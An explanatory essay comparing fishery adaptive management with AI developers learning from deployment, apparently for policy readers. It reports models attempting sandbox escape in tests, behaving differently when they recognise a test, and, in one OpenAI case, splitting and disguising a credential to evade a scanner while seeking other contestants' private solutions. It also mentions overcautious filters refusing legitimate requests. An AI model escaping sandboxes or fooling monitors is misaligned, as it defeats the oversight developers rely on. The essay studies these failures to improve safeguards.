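Managers of a cod fishery deal with the same species every year, but each new AI model is in some respects a new system, and lessons from the last one may not apply. Anthropic tested whether its models would try to break out of a simulated sandbox when they could not finish a task inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 56 per cent of runs, Opus 4.7 in 48 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 35 per cent. The rate then rose to 59 per cent for Mythos 5, although extrapolating from the previous three results would have predicted a further fall. It dropped to 15 per cent for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the exact ranking depends on details of the test, but those details are unlikely to explain swings this large.

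Data about users seem to keep more of their usefulness. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on the old WildChat conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Forecasts from the old conversations also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the researchers caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do. If a new model can send payments, for example, conversations with an older model that couldn't will reveal little about how the new one handles money.

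AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results before release can overstate how safe a model will be in use.

People who misuse AI adapt to its safeguards. Fishery managers face a milder form of this problem, because crews learn where to find fish and sometimes hide their catches. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, which is a clear benefit of learning from deployment, but the lessons come only from the operations it caught.

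The AI system may also work around a safeguard itself. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to recover other contestants' private solutions, and a scanner stopped it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Fewer alarms from the scanner would therefore not have shown that the model was behaving better.

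A fishery manager who sets a bad quota can set a different one the next year, but some AI releases end the developer's ability to learn from the model's use and correct mistakes. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and modify them. The company can no longer withdraw the model, update its safeguards or see most of what people do with it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that decisions to share the weights of increasingly capable models should take into account how a malicious person could alter them.

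Competition also weakens control. Johnson and Pine recommend adaptive management only where the manager has moderate to high control, and they warn against using it where several decision makers pursue their own agendas. An AI developer that pauses a release controls only its own product. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards decline across the industry. If each new release may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest product already on the market, ten such increases raise the permitted risk to 2.6 times the original. Fishing countries compete too, but the tuna commission sets one total catch for all its members, and AI developers have no equivalent.

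A developer can limit a risky model to its own staff, as OpenAI did with the long-running model, but the data then come from people who differ from the public. Employees know the system well and have good reason to report its faults. They are unlikely to use it for fraud, and few will bring it personal crises, as some members of the public do. A low rate of trouble among staff is therefore weak evidence that a public release would be safe. Staff may also give a model access to valuable code and internal systems, so internal use can carry risks that a public chatbot doesn't.

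### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI's case for learning through gradual release assumes that AI itself will develop gradually. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It then expected a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It now sees the first AGI as "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, each system is good practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

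OpenAI has evidence that it learns things from deployment that it does not learn from research. About two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". More recently, its tests of the long-running model before internal use did not reveal the behaviour described above. OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it was limiting and monitoring access. It then paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

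On 20 July 2026 OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards during internal use in the several weeks since it had restored access. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face. The two reports are consistent because they cover different settings, but they show that a few weeks without serious evasion in one setting provide little evidence about another.

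Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that some failures allow no second attempt. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He writes that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence", because people can learn only from experiments they survive. They will therefore have to learn from systems that could not have killed them and apply those lessons to one that could, and that system may be able to work out that its position has changed. Yudkowsky compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

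Yudkowsky also doubts that planning to fix mistakes later removes the danger, because a mistake may destroy the means of fixing it. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates and NASA lost it. Similarly, an AI developer's ability to restore an old version would be useless if the new version had copied itself elsewhere or disabled the controls.

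Yudkowsky acknowledges that earlier attempts teach something. He writes that NASA's Mars Observer, lost in 1993 just before it reached orbit, might have failed even sooner without the experience of earlier probes. A commenter on the essay objects that many people who favour learning from present systems also accept that there will be a first critical attempt, and that the real disagreement is about how much of what they learn will still apply by then.

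This objection seems right, and neither side can answer the question yet. Yudkowsky's examples are all failures, so they show that earlier lessons can fall short but not how often they do. OpenAI's examples come from systems whose mistakes the company survived and could correct. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users or release only tools the AI has developed.

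The two positions fit different risks. Johnson and Pine say adaptive management suits recurring decisions where data can reduce the uncertainty and the manager can still change the decision. Applying their test to AI gives roughly the following result.

| Risk | Does experience accumulate? | Can the developer repair the harm? | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery or false statements | Yes, quickly | Often | Gradual release |
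| Fraud and ordinary hacking | Yes, though attackers adapt | Partly | Gradual release with close monitoring |
| Help with a biological weapon | Hardly, since one success could be a catastrophe | No | Tests and restrictions before release |
| Loss of control over a far more capable AI | Perhaps only from weaker systems | Perhaps not | Planning for no second attempt |

Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that irreversible or global harms remove the feedback that let other industries improve after accidents. One product can involve several of these risks. A developer can reasonably adjust a chatbot's tone after release and still refuse to find out by experience whether it helps people make a pathogen.

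### What developers could borrow, and at what cost

The simplest remedy is to consider more explanations. When the number of flagged conversations falls, staff could write down every plausible reason, including that the safeguard has stopped working, and what they would expect to see if each were true. Few companies commit to anything like this. Stelling and colleagues scored most of them near zero on promises to look for risks they had not already identified. Considering more explanations takes staff time and slows decisions, because choosing among ten requires more data than choosing between two. A longer list can still leave out the right explanation, as Boettiger found with 42 variants of the same wrong curve.

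Developers could also write their response rules in advance. Johnson and Pine recommend this for the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam, where smallmouth bass may be invading from the reservoir above. They would have agencies state competing hypotheses, choose monitoring that can distinguish between them, and specify beforehand how each result will change what the agencies do. Agencies there currently feel pressure to produce a single forecast of how bad the invasion will be. A developer could similarly commit to restricting a feature within a day if a random sample shows more than a set number of dangerous replies. That commitment would make it harder to explain away bad news just before a launch. But a badly chosen rule does damage until someone changes it, and attackers who know the threshold can try to stay below it. A strict rule also inconveniences ordinary users. OpenAI made the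 first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

Small, reversible experiments can supply evidence that ordinary use does not, if they are large enough to be informative. With AI, some experiments can be run without showing users any faulty replies. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the unrepresentative sample. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a risky subject, and a fault appears in one in 10,000 of those, or one in 10 million overall. A random sample of a million conversations would probably miss the fault. A million replayed conversations on the risky subject should contain about 100 cases, and dividing the observed rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all conversations. However, the developer must already know which subject is risky.

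If a developer experiments by loosening a filter for a random 1 per cent of users, any harm falls on people who did not agree to the risk, and perhaps on others who do not use the product. Such an experiment may be acceptable for a filter that blocks rude jokes, but not for one that blocks help with explosives.

Finally, a developer could decide in advance what would make it reopen its whole risk model, much as the tuna commission checks every year for exceptional circumstances. Sensible triggers include a new ability, an incident that none of the existing explanations predicted, or a badly wrong forecast. It is hard to decide how wrong a forecast must be. If OpenAI had reopened its risk model whenever a forecast was off by a factor of ten, calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would have triggered a review. At a factor of 1.5, about half of its forecasts would have triggered one, and staff would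 soon have stopped taking the reviews seriously. A review also takes skilled people away from other safety work, and its conclusions may be wrong.

All these remedies slow down changes, and leaving a system unchanged can also do harm. Boettiger's manager who never learned did well only because the original policy happened to be right. A developer that leaves a safeguard alone while attackers improve accepts more risk each month, and one that keeps an overcautious filter continues to refuse legitimate requests from doctors or security researchers. Anthropic has found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and if it had insisted on finding one before replacing the model, people would still be using the version that tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of test runs, instead of a successor that never did.
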